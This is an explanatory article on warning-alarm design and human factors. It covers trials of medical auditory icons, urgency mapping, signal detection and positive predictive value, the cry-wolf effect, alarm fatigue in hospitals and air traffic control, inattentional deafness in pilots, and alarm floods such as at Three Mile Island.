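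In a 2018 study, Richard McNeer and colleagues tested the icons on clinicians, most of them trainee anaesthesiologists in Miami. Half learned the melodies and half the icons before a 20-minute session with a simulated patient. The icon group identified about 80 per cent of the alarms and the melody group fewer than 40 per cent, and the icon group responded about a third faster. Edworthy and colleagues (2018) say the clinicians learned eight alarms, but Edworthy later said four. The difference matters most for the melody group's score, because guessing would produce 12.5 per cent with eight alarms but 25 per cent with four, which is not very far below what the group achieved.

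The IEC amended its standard in 2020 to recommend the icons. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, tested three of them on 83 volunteers who were also doing a 2-back task, which psychologists use to occupy attention and memory. Letters appeared one at a time on a screen, and the volunteers pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. Meanwhile, alarms sounded repeatedly over about four minutes, as they might when a patient's breathing fails and a falling oxygen level sets off a second alarm.

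The volunteers heard either icons or tones. Some learned each sound by the problem it signalled, such as "respiratory rate", while others learned the same sounds as "first", "second" and "third".

| Sounds | Labels | Alarms identified | Mean response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | Problem | 10.5 | 2.97 |
| Icons | Order | 10.9 | 2.87 |
| Tones | Problem | 9.5 | 3.37 |
| Tones | Order | 9.7 | 3.82 |

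The first scenario contained 12 alarms, so these scores are probably averages out of 12, or about 89 per cent for icons and 80 per cent for tones. The volunteers who heard icons did no worse on the letters overall, so they did not score better by neglecting that task.

The advantage here is about one alarm in 12, much smaller than in the earlier experiments. One reason is surely that three sounds are easier to remember than eight. The volunteers were also students with a mean age of 20, working online with headphones, and the program told them after each answer whether they were right. The tones were the existing general alarm and two adaptations the researchers made for the study, rather than the old set of melodies. The general alarm and one of the adaptations shared a rhythm and their first three notes, so more varied tones might have done better.

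### Is it the meaning or the variety?

Unlike the old melodies, auditory icons resemble what they signal and sound very different from one another. If resemblance is what helps, a designer needs a good metaphor for every alarm. If variety is enough, abstract sounds with different rhythms and timbres might work nearly as well.

In the 2025 experiment, volunteers who learned a breathing sound as "first" did just as well as those who learned it as "respiratory rate", even though the sound has no obvious connection with "first". With three sounds, therefore, variety among the sounds may account for most of the benefit. Edworthy and colleagues concluded instead that numbering alarms offers no advantage over naming the problem, but their result fits Patterson's finding that listeners confuse sounds with a common pattern.

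With larger sets, meaning also seems to matter. Edworthy describes a 2020 experiment in which people learned icons more easily than tones but had much more difficulty with icons that sounded alike. She concludes that it helps both to link sounds to their meanings and to make them different from each other. The 2017 experiment is consistent with this, as tunes modelled on the names of the eight conditions were easier to learn than the old melodies but harder than the icons. Some conditions also suit a metaphor better than others. For example, listeners learned the heartbeat more easily than the churning water.

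Edworthy argues that the traditional limit of six or seven alarms therefore applies only to abstract sounds that are alike in most respects. People easily recognise hundreds of everyday sounds. The argument is plausible, but the tests covered at most eight alarms, and everyday sounds do not usually require a particular response within seconds.

Measurements of the sounds themselves confirm that the new set is more varied. Ishida and Fujii (2025), in *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy*, compared the alarms' spectrograms, which chart the frequencies in a sound over time, and scored their similarity on a scale with a maximum of 1. Every pair of old alarms scored above 0.99, while pairs of new ones scored between 0.886 and 0.985. A computer program also identified the new alarms more accurately when the researchers mixed them with noise. When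 two alarms sounded at once, it named both correctly only about half the time for the new set and less than a fifth of the time for the old. The program's accuracy may not match a nurse's, and nobody knows how a difference of 0.1 in similarity affects human error.

Edworthy is an author on nearly all the favourable tests of these particular icons with human listeners. She discloses that she led the research behind the 2020 sounds and now represents the UK on the committee revising the standard. Other laboratories had found auditory icons easier to learn before the hospital project began, so the general idea does not depend on her work. But a trial of the full set on working wards, run by people who did not help design it, would be more useful than another experiment with students.

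### Speech and added pointers

The most obvious way to convey an alarm's meaning is with words. Patterson considered voice warnings easy to learn and difficult to forget or confuse. Edworthy and colleagues acknowledge that speech can outperform auditory icons, as can spearcons, which are speech recordings sped up to last only a moment.

The committee reportedly had three reasons for not considering speech for the medical standard. A worldwide standard would have had to specify languages, probably including English. Devices had difficulty reproducing speech at the time. Patients and visitors would also have understood every alarm. The language problem is serious, but the technical problem is a less convincing reason to prefer auditory icons, which also need a good loudspeaker. Icons may also be only partly private, because one that a nurse can learn in one hearing may mean something to a frightened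 relative.

Where people are already talking, a spoken warning is difficult to talk over, takes longer than a tone, and can be overlooked among the other voices. Patterson therefore recommended a distinctive sound followed by a key word or two for the most urgent warnings, and a single attention-getting sound followed by a full spoken phrase for less urgent ones. Spearcons save time, but they take considerable effort to understand while doing something else, according to Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025, *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*).

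The IEC committee instead chose to combine each icon with a pointer, a short abstract sound. Without the pointer, a nurse might mistake a recorded kettle for a real one. The pointer also indicates priority, with five fast pulses for high and three slower ones for medium. Listeners could detect the high-priority pointer even in noise that was four times louder.

Shin and colleagues tried to convey more information with the pointer, using four alarms to indicate whether a patient's blood pressure was rising or falling and whether the change was moderate or severe. All four used the same heartbeat icon, so listeners could tell them apart only by the pointer. The researchers compared an existing set of pointers with a new one that added gliding notes and a rougher tone. They asked 26 clinicians and 19 students to identify the alarms while fitting pegs into a board. Accuracy was 80 per cent with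 the old pointers and 90 per cent with the new ones, with no clear difference in speed. People recognised rising pressure more reliably than falling pressure (89 per cent against 81 per cent).

Ten per cent of answers were still wrong with only four alarms to choose from. These errors matter more than errors about a priority signal would, because a clinician who mistakes falling for rising blood pressure may treat the wrong problem. A pointer that encodes direction is also an abstract code that people have to learn, which the icons were meant to avoid.

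### Making urgent alarms sound urgent

Even someone who cannot identify an alarm may hear that it is urgent. Urgency mapping means assigning the most urgent-sounding alarms to the most urgent conditions. A sound generally seems more urgent when its pulses come faster, it is louder, or its pitch glides rapidly. Slightly irregular harmonics can have the same effect. The current medical standard lists speed, rhythm, repetition, duration, pitch and the way a sound swells and fades as features designers can use.

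Some of these features can convey urgency while others show which system is involved. *An evaluation of the urgency, similarity, and identification of aural alerts*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, tested flight-deck sounds in which rhythm and melody marked the system and tempo marked the urgency. Listeners rated the slowest versions as less urgent than the moderate and fast ones. In *Empirical Studies Concerning Aural Alerts for Cockpit Use*, a later study at the same university, 12 people learned 12 sounds, divided into four sets with three levels of urgency each. They named both the set and the level correctly in about 96 per cent of trials, whether they were doing a tracking task by hand or watching it run automatically. People can usually identify only half as many sounds by pitch alone, which shows the value of varying more than one dimension. However, the training was brief and the test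 followed soon after it.

Designers often fail to match how urgent a warning sounds to how urgent the situation is. Patterson found flight decks where the signals for passenger evacuation and radio calls pulsed faster than warnings that required immediate action, and so sounded more urgent. A crew that hears a radio call signal and one of these warnings together may attend to the radio call first. When designers rely on volume, nearly everything sounds like an emergency. According to Patterson, crews expecting a loud warning during a routine manoeuvre sometimes had one pilot sit with a finger over the cancel button. When a warning sounded unexpectedly, they looked for the button before looking for the problem.

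The new medical alarms may also have a mismatch between their priority and how people respond to them. Ferreira and colleagues played single pulses from the high-priority and medium-priority pointers among the steady beeps of an oxygen monitor. The 27 students who completed the test responded faster to the medium-priority pulse than to the high-priority one. In a separate group of 29, recordings of brain activity also showed a stronger automatic response to the medium-priority pulse.

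The background sound may explain this. The high-priority pulse has a spectral centroid (a weighted average of the frequencies in a sound) of 1,526 hertz, close to the 1,450 hertz of the monitor's beep. The medium-priority pulse has a centroid of 825 hertz, so it may stand out more. The high-priority pulse was also only a third as long. The result does not show that clinicians would respond to the actual alarms in the wrong order, because a single pulse has no tempo, and tempo is one of the main differences between the complete pointers. It does suggest that designers should test how urgent an alarm seems when heard with the sounds already in the room.

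### Slow adoption

By 2025, uptake of the new alarms still appeared slow to Edworthy and colleagues, who gave no figures. Manufacturers do not have to comply with IEC 60601-1-8, although doing so helps them get devices approved for sale. According to Edworthy's 2023 account, the amended standard still permits the old melodies. A device that can store more than one set of sounds must include the icons but does not have to use them. Manufacturers can also claim compliance with their own sounds if they show that these perform better. Habit is another obstacle, since clinicians expect a medical alarm to beep.

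Many devices use neither the eight melodies nor the icons. Edworthy and colleagues write that breathing, oxygen and heart problems typically all set off the same general alarm, which repeats after a minute or so. A nurse who hears it again has to work out whether the first problem is continuing or a second one has started. The Helios crew had the same difficulty with a horn that had only two possible meanings.

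The committee was working on a fourth edition of the standard in March 2025. Shin and colleagues hope it will adopt better pointers. Withdrawing permission for the old melodies may matter more, because otherwise manufacturers can keep selling the sounds clinicians already expect.

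## How do false alarms change the response to a true one?

A nurse can recognise an alarm at once and still be slow to go to the patient, because the last twenty alarms from that bed were false and the nurse has learned to expect another false one. How often an alarm is false depends on how well the device detects the danger, how readily its designers set it to sound, and how rare the danger is.

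### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well a person or machine can pick out a signal, such as a real danger, from background noise. Besides a false alarm, the outcome can be a hit, which is a warning when the danger is present; a miss, which is silence when it is present; or a correct rejection, which is silence when it is absent.

Some errors are unavoidable when safe and dangerous conditions can produce the same reading. Suppose the gas detector in the hotel's boiler room reads 20 on average in clean air and 40 during a leak. Draughts and cleaning fumes make both readings vary, with a standard deviation of 10. The bell rings whenever the reading exceeds a threshold. If the readings follow a normal curve, the choice of threshold has these results:

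| Threshold | Leaks that ring the bell | Checks of clean air that ring the bell |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 66% | 5% |
| 30 | 84% | 16% |
| 24 | 95% | 34% |

Lowering the threshold from 30 to 24 catches 11 more leaks in every hundred but more than doubles the false alarms. The detector's sensitivity, *d*′, stays the same because it is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, or (40 − 20) / 10 = 2. Only a more sensitive detector can reduce both misses and false alarms. For example, a steadier sensor with a standard deviation of 5 would have a *d*′ of 4. With the threshold at 30, it would catch 98 per cent of leaks and ring in 2 per cent of checks of clean air.

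Designers generally choose a low alarm threshold, according to Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. This choice ignores how a false alarm affects the caretaker's response to the next one. It looks sensible when each alarm is considered alone, because a missed leak could destroy the hotel, while a false alarm only makes him walk downstairs.

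### How many warnings are true?

The share of warnings that are true is their positive predictive value, or PPV. It follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with how common the danger was to begin with. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of all checks in which the danger is present. Let *h* be the share of dangers that set off a warning, and *f* the share of safe checks that do. True warnings then make up *b* × *h* of all checks, and false ones make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. The PPV is the true warnings divided by all warnings:

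PPV = *bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose a danger is present in 1 out of 10,000 checks, and a detector catches 99 per cent of dangers but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe checks. In a million checks, it catches 99 of the 100 dangers and gives 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 safe checks. Only about 1 in 100 of its warnings is true.

This is an excellent detector, with a *d*′ of about 4.7. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a *d*′ of 5 as nearly perfect. But safe checks outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms. Catching every danger would barely change the PPV. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 9 per cent, and half the warnings would be true only if the false-alarm rate were about as low as the base rate. The detector's silence is very reliable, with one missed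 danger in almost 990,000 silent checks.

Experts find this reasoning hard when the figures are given as percentages. Schuler describes a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 48 physicians had to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They were right in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 per cent when given counts of people, like the counts of checks above.

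A warning with a low PPV can still be worth answering. If a response costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* when the warning is true, responding is worthwhile on average if PPV × *L* is greater than *c*. With a PPV of 1 per cent, the loss has to be more than 100 times the cost of responding. A hotel owner would willingly send the caretaker downstairs a hundred times to prevent one explosion, but the caretaker may stop responding after repeated false alarms.

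Published figures can be misread because writers use "false-alarm rate" to mean either the share of safe checks that set off a warning or the share of warnings that are false. In the example, the first is 1 per cent and the second is 99 per cent. The figures below for hospitals and air traffic control use the second meaning.

### Do people stop responding?

People who have experienced many false alarms may respond slowly to a true one or not at all. This is the cry-wolf effect, named after the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). In experiments, most people tend to answer a share of alarms that roughly matches the share that are true. James Bliss and colleagues studied this habit, called probability matching, in 1995. Schuler reports that just under 10 per cent of participants in that study instead ignored an alarm that was right 25 per cent of the time and always followed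 one that was right 75 per cent of the time.

Matching, or answering the same proportion of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 70 per cent are true and missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, answering all of them is right 70 per cent of the time. Answering a random 70 per cent is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and leaves three in ten true alarms unanswered.

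In 1995 David Getty and colleagues found that people also respond more slowly to a warning with a lower positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true. People spend some of this delay checking whether the alarm is true. Schuler combined the results of earlier experiments and found that as PPV fell, people acted less often on an alarm alone and more often looked at other information first.

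Being able to check an alarm makes a large difference to whether people ignore it. Schuler describes four experiments that Dietrich Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. Between 10 and 90 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the group. When participants could not check the alarms, some ignored at least nine in ten, but only in groups where half or fewer were true. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But when the researchers made their other task harder, participants began ignoring alarms again.

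Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared aided and unaided performance using 35 results from 20 studies and concluded that people would do better without an aid if its reliability fell below about 70 per cent. According to Schuler, reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation in performance, so other features of the task must matter a good deal.

The 70 per cent rule is easy to misapply to rare dangers. Reliability is the share of all the aid's outputs that are correct, including the times it correctly gives no warning. The detector in the worked example is 99 per cent reliable by this measure, although 99 per cent of its warnings are false. Reliability and the share of warnings that are true differ less in laboratories, where researchers make dangers far more common than they usually are at work.

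### Compliance and reliance

People also learn from an alarm's misses, so the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when it is silent. A pilot who does both works on other tasks while the alarm is silent and checks the gauges as soon as it sounds. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

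Wickens and colleagues tested this on 39 student pilots, who flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched for ten system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told pilots which kind of error to expect.

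| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload (seconds) | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Time until first look at the gauges, high workload (seconds) | 19 | 4.5 | 16 | 4 |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

At low workload, every group detected every failure. At high workload, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, almost as long as pilots with no alarm took after a failure. Pilots whose alarm was prone to misses looked within 4 seconds when it sounded, but spent more time watching the gauges while it was silent. Meyer's theory predicts this pattern. Each group had about ten pilots, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

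Unexpectedly, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect alarm, although their alarm missed only one failure. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, followed this up with 32 students, who steered a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that required mental arithmetic to read. A failure occurred in 40 of 80 trials. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded for all 40 failures and in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Yet students with this alarm steered worse than those with the perfect alarm even in trials where their alarm stayed silent, evidently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to.

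Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, while misses appear to damage only reliance. The students may have come to distrust the device in general, or they may have watched the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm, since 44 per cent of alarms were false. Watching the gauge partly worked, because they reported a failure after 93 per cent of true alarms and only 35 per cent of false ones. But they still detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm.

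This does not mean designers should always accept more misses to avoid false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used a display that warned of nearby aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less but did better at the flying task. According to Schuler, they also judged conflicts more accurately with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each. The students in the earlier experiment had a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, so checking each doubtful alarm may have taken unusual effort.

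### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to warnings after exposure to many of them, most of which need no action. In 2010 the American press reported that a hospital patient had died after several alarms sounded for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

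In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) measured how many alarms nurses face by recording every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

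Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm, using seven electrocardiogram traces along with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8 per cent to be false. Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93 per cent marked episodes too short to treat. The monitor sounded this alarm after six abnormal beats at a rate of 100 or more a minute, which can take less than four seconds.

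The 88.8 per cent applies only to those six kinds of alarm. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 85 to 99 per cent, which combines false alarms with those that have no clinical significance. It also reports that a nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient while on duty, whereas *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives the same numbers per patient per day. These ranges show that the problem is large but are too imprecise for comparing hospitals.

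Counts of monitor alarms also leave out many of the alarms nurses hear. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit, and 199 of them came from equipment other than monitors, such as pumps and ventilators.

Researchers know much less about how these alarms affect nurses' responses than about how many there are. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a 2023 study, notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly the number of alarms affects it. The word "fatigue" suggests that exposure wears people down, which would mean that shorter shifts or fewer alarms should help. But the laboratory results suggest that people learn how often an alarm is right. If so, the share of false alarms matters more than the total. Hospital data cannot easily separate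 these explanations, because nurses who hear many alarms hear mostly false ones.

*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses in early 2024, found no significant difference in reported fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If exposure to alarms alone caused fatigue, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it. But a survey of this size could miss a moderate difference, and it measured what nurses said about alarms rather than how quickly they responded.

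### Controllers who acted before the alert

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns that two aircraft may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts from American control centres. Of these, 45 per cent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. A companion paper by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, found no link between the rate of false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close.

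Air traffic controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They already follow the aircraft on radar, so the alert serves as a second check. A nurse who hears an alarm from another room has no such view of the patient. The finding about controllers agrees with Manzey's experiments, in which people who could check an alarm rarely dismissed it outright.

There may still be a limit to how many false alerts controllers can tolerate. More than half of the alerts in this study were true, compared with about one in nine of the heart alarms in San Francisco. The researchers also compared only a few centres, so they could have missed a small effect.

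Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, studied a much worse system in West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. No incident resulted, but two true alerts are little evidence of how well the controllers would respond to the next one.

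Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts at American en-route centres were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. This method could count a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it, which would hide the effect of false alarms on responses to true ones.

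### Better sensors

Most of the false alerts in West Africa had a technical cause. The system combined radar with position reports from the aircraft, and when the two disagreed it could show one aircraft as two tracks and warn of a collision between them. These duplicate tracks caused 258 of the 315 alerts. Removing them would spare controllers more than four-fifths of the interruptions, but only 2 of the remaining 57 alerts would be true. Diack and colleagues traced most of the other false alerts to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record before it had left their airspace, so they also recommended changing that practice.

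In the San Francisco hospital, some monitors missed heartbeats that were faint in one ECG trace but clear in another. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use every available trace. This should raise sensitivity without adding misses, so it is preferable to a higher threshold. Drew and colleagues had all seven traces when they judged the alarms, so they could see the missing beats, but they did not measure how many false alarms a redesigned monitor would give.

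### Delays and settings for each patient

With a delay, an alarm sounds only if an abnormal reading persists. Suppose the detector in the worked example had to find a danger in two successive checks before sounding. If its errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1 to 0.01 per cent, the detection rate would fall only from 99 to 98 per cent, and about half its warnings would be true. The real gain would be smaller because errors tend to last. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can disturb the reading for several checks in a row.

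Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some alarms, including those for brief changes in one part of the ECG trace. The short episodes of ventricular tachycardia suggest that waiting a few seconds could prevent many alarms that need no treatment. But a delay also postpones every true alarm, so it is more suitable for alarms about gradual changes in a reading than for alarms about a stopped heart.

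The right threshold differs between patients. An alarm for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, is useful when the rhythm begins but not when it sounds all day for someone who always has it. Drew and colleagues suggest warning only when the rhythm starts or stops, and prompting nurses to adjust other alarm limits for each patient. Local settings can also add to the number of audible alarms. The hospital had added a beep to six kinds of alarm that the manufacturer had set to show as silent text, including those for atrial fibrillation and a slow heartbeat.

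These proposals follow from the causes that Drew and colleagues identified, but their study counted alarms and did not test a remedy. A trial would need to do more than count the alarms eliminated, since switching off the monitor would eliminate them all. It should also count missed emergencies and measure how quickly nurses respond to the remaining true alarms.

Adjustable settings introduce new errors. For example, a nurse may silence an alarm for one patient and forget to restore it for the next. To address a similar risk on flight decks, the FAA advises that pilots should not be able to suppress a faulty alert by accident or reflex, and that a clear indication should remain while an alert is manually inhibited.

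### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

An ordinary alarm doesn't show how far a reading is above the threshold. With the threshold at 30, the hotel's gas bell rings the same way for a reading of 32 as for one of 60. Under the assumptions used earlier, a reading of 32 is only about 1.5 times as likely during a leak as in clean air, while a reading of 60 is about 400 times as likely. A likelihood alarm conveys some of this difference, for example by using one signal for a possible leak and another for a probable one. The caretaker can then finish what he is doing before checking a possible leak, but check a probable one immediately.

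Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested the idea in 1988. By Schuler's account, six students tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring numbers, using either a simple alarm or one with four levels. Each completed thousands of trials. The four-level alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult, which is when an operator most needs help deciding what to interrupt. However, six students are too few for a firm conclusion.

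Later results are mixed. In a 2017 radar experiment that Schuler describes, a visual likelihood alarm changed how readily people reported a target and where they looked, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which a fairly sensitive aid provided a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People used the aid so poorly that they performed far less efficiently than two people working together.

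The kind of likelihood information may matter. Schuler cites a 2009 experiment in which participants who knew the PPV of an aid for telling friend from enemy relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. In a 2004 experiment, people who learned how often an aid detected real failures did no better. A person who has just heard an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true, and the detection rate alone does not provide that. In Schuler's own experiments, participants with likelihood information adapted to the aid only slightly faster than those who learned from experience.

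A graded alarm also gives people more signals to tell apart, and they may come to ignore the lowest level. This does little harm if the problems at that level can wait, but if a designer assigns a serious danger to it, people may miss that danger.

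## What happens to warnings when the operator is overloaded?

Suppose a hotel's boiler runs low on water while the caretaker is on the phone to a plumber about a burst pipe upstairs, searching a diagram for the right valve and describing what he sees. The low-water alarm beeps a few metres away. It has never given a false alarm, and at any other time he could easily hear it over the noise of the room, but he doesn't notice it and later insists that it did not sound.

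This is inattentional deafness, the failure to notice an audible sound because attention is elsewhere. The alarm was loud enough to rule out masking, and the operator had no reason to distrust it, which rules out the cry-wolf effect.

### Alarms that pilots do not hear

*The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness*, a 2022 review, includes the demands of the task itself among the reasons pilots do not respond to alarms. Investigators tend to assume that a pilot who did not respond either heard the alarm or had poor hearing. The review lists three common explanations and judges them insufficient. Pilots may distrust the alarm after too many false ones, they may find the noise so irritating that they silence it without thinking about its meaning, or age and years of cockpit noise may have damaged their hearing.

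*The unnoticed zoo*, a study of people's failure to notice animal sounds in music, describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie that isolates this effect. A brief, unexpected tone sounded while people did a visual task. When the task was easy, 21 of 28 people noticed the tone, but when it was harder, only seven of 28 did. However, the tone had nothing to do with their task, whereas a pilot has good reason to listen for alarms.

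Simulator experiments have shown that pilots can fail to notice a critical alarm that is clearly audible. Frédéric Dehais and colleagues at ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace institute, tested pilots in this way. Labedan, Menant and colleagues studied 14 pilots in *Missing critical auditory alarms in aeronautics*, and *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* followed with 28 general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the armed forces. These experiments are good evidence that the failure can happen to trained people who have reason to heed the alarm, but the samples are too small, and the emergencies too carefully arranged, to show how often it happens to airline crews.

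The variety of alarms may add to the load. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people listened for tones during a simulated aviation task while the researchers varied the task's mental demands and the number of different tones, from one to three. Evidence that either factor can impair attention to sounds prompted the study. If variety does have this effect, each sound a manufacturer adds to a flight deck may make the existing ones slightly easier to miss, as well as harder to remember.

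### What brain recordings add

An operator who does not respond to an alarm may not have heard it, or may have heard it and been too busy to respond. In *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, participants in a brain scanner flew through a simulated air race and pressed a joystick button when they heard an alarm. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the difficult flying, so a participant who did not press the button might still have heard the alarm.

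Brain recordings can help separate these possibilities because they do not depend on the button. The most useful signal so far is the P300, a change in voltage at the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a person registers a sound that matters to their task. For *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*, Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) recorded it during an aviation task with high or low mental load, in which participants had to ignore a standard tone and report a different one. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, a study of air traffic control, reports that the P300 was smaller when inattentional deafness occurred.

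If people had fully registered the tones but not pressed the button, their P300 should have been normal. The smaller response therefore suggests that they did not give the tones their full attention. They may still have noticed the tones faintly, since that might also produce a small P300.

The P300 is also hard to use in a cockpit. Other brain activity obscures it, so researchers usually average many trials. Averaging 100 trials reduces random noise to a tenth, but a real alarm may sound only once. For now, the method is more useful for comparing alarm designs in a laboratory than for detecting missed alarms in flight.

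In *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022) tried to identify missed alarms from single trials. Their algorithm distinguished missed from detected alarms with up to 76.4 per cent accuracy when trained on all participants, and 90.5 per cent for the best individual. If a pilot missed 10 per cent of alarms and the algorithm were 76.4 per cent accurate for missed and detected alarms alike, then out of 1,000 alarms it would correctly flag about 76 missed ones and wrongly flag about 212 that the pilot had heard, so a cockpit that repeated every flagged alarm would mostly repeat alarms the pilot had heard.

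Researchers also disagree about why overloaded operators miss alarms. The usual theory is that a demanding task uses up a limited supply of attention, leaving too little to notice an alarm through any sense. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, a study of 13 pilots in a moving simulator, considers the alternative that vision suppresses hearing through direct connections in the brain. Some evidence favours a special role for vision. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, Murphy and colleagues ran four experiments in which people had to listen rather than look, and never found that a more demanding task made them miss more sounds. But the listening tasks may not have been demanding enough to produce the effect.

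If looking suppresses hearing, a pilot who misses a horn might still notice a vibrating seat or control column. If the pilot has run out of attention, a vibration will have to compete for it too, and the better remedy is to give the pilot less to do.

### Stress and startle

Stress makes people concentrate on whatever seems most important and take in less of everything else. This narrowing is often useful because it shuts out distractions. It does harm when the first interpretation is wrong, because people then overlook the evidence that would correct it. The Helios crew focused on the cooling fans while the cabin altitude gauge was above their heads, which fits this pattern, though lack of oxygen could also explain it.

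A sudden loud sound startles people, making them flinch before they have identified it and briefly interrupting what they were doing. They may then respond in a practised way or try to stop the noise. Patterson's rule that each pulse should get louder gradually is meant to prevent startle.

Designers have reasons to make an alarm both more noticeable and less abrupt. One way to do both is to start the alarm at a moderate level and add a second signal, such as a vibration, if nobody responds. This takes a few seconds longer, so it would suit a slowly emptying boiler better than an aircraft about to hit the ground.

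### How one fault sets off many alarms

So far the caretaker has had one alarm to deal with. Now suppose the hotel installs a screen listing alarms from the whole heating system. At three in the morning a fuse blows, and the pump that moves water from the feed tank to the boiler stops.

| Minutes after the fuse blows | Alarm | Cause | Action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feed pump stopped | Blown fuse | Replace the fuse |
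| 0 | Feed flow low | The pump has stopped | None |
| 4 | Boiler water low | The boiler is still turning water into steam | Shut off the burner immediately |
| 6 | Feed tank about to overflow | Water is entering the tank but not leaving it | Close the filling valve |
| 7 | Steam pressure low | The caretaker has shut off the burner | None |
| 9 | Hot water too cool | The burner is off | None |
| 10 | Laundry steam low | The burner is off | None |
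| 12 | Radiators too cool | The burner is off | None |

All eight alarms come from one fault, and the caretaker's correct response set off half of them. Only three need action, although all eight are accurate and an engineer could justify each one.

An operator can probably handle eight alarms in 12 minutes. A refinery or power station has far more sensors and more connections between machines, so a single fault can produce an alarm flood, with more alarms in a short time than the operator can read and act on. The flood comes when the operator most needs time to think.

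### Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania shut down after a fault in another part of the plant. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One of the operators, Faust, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it wasn't giving them any useful information.

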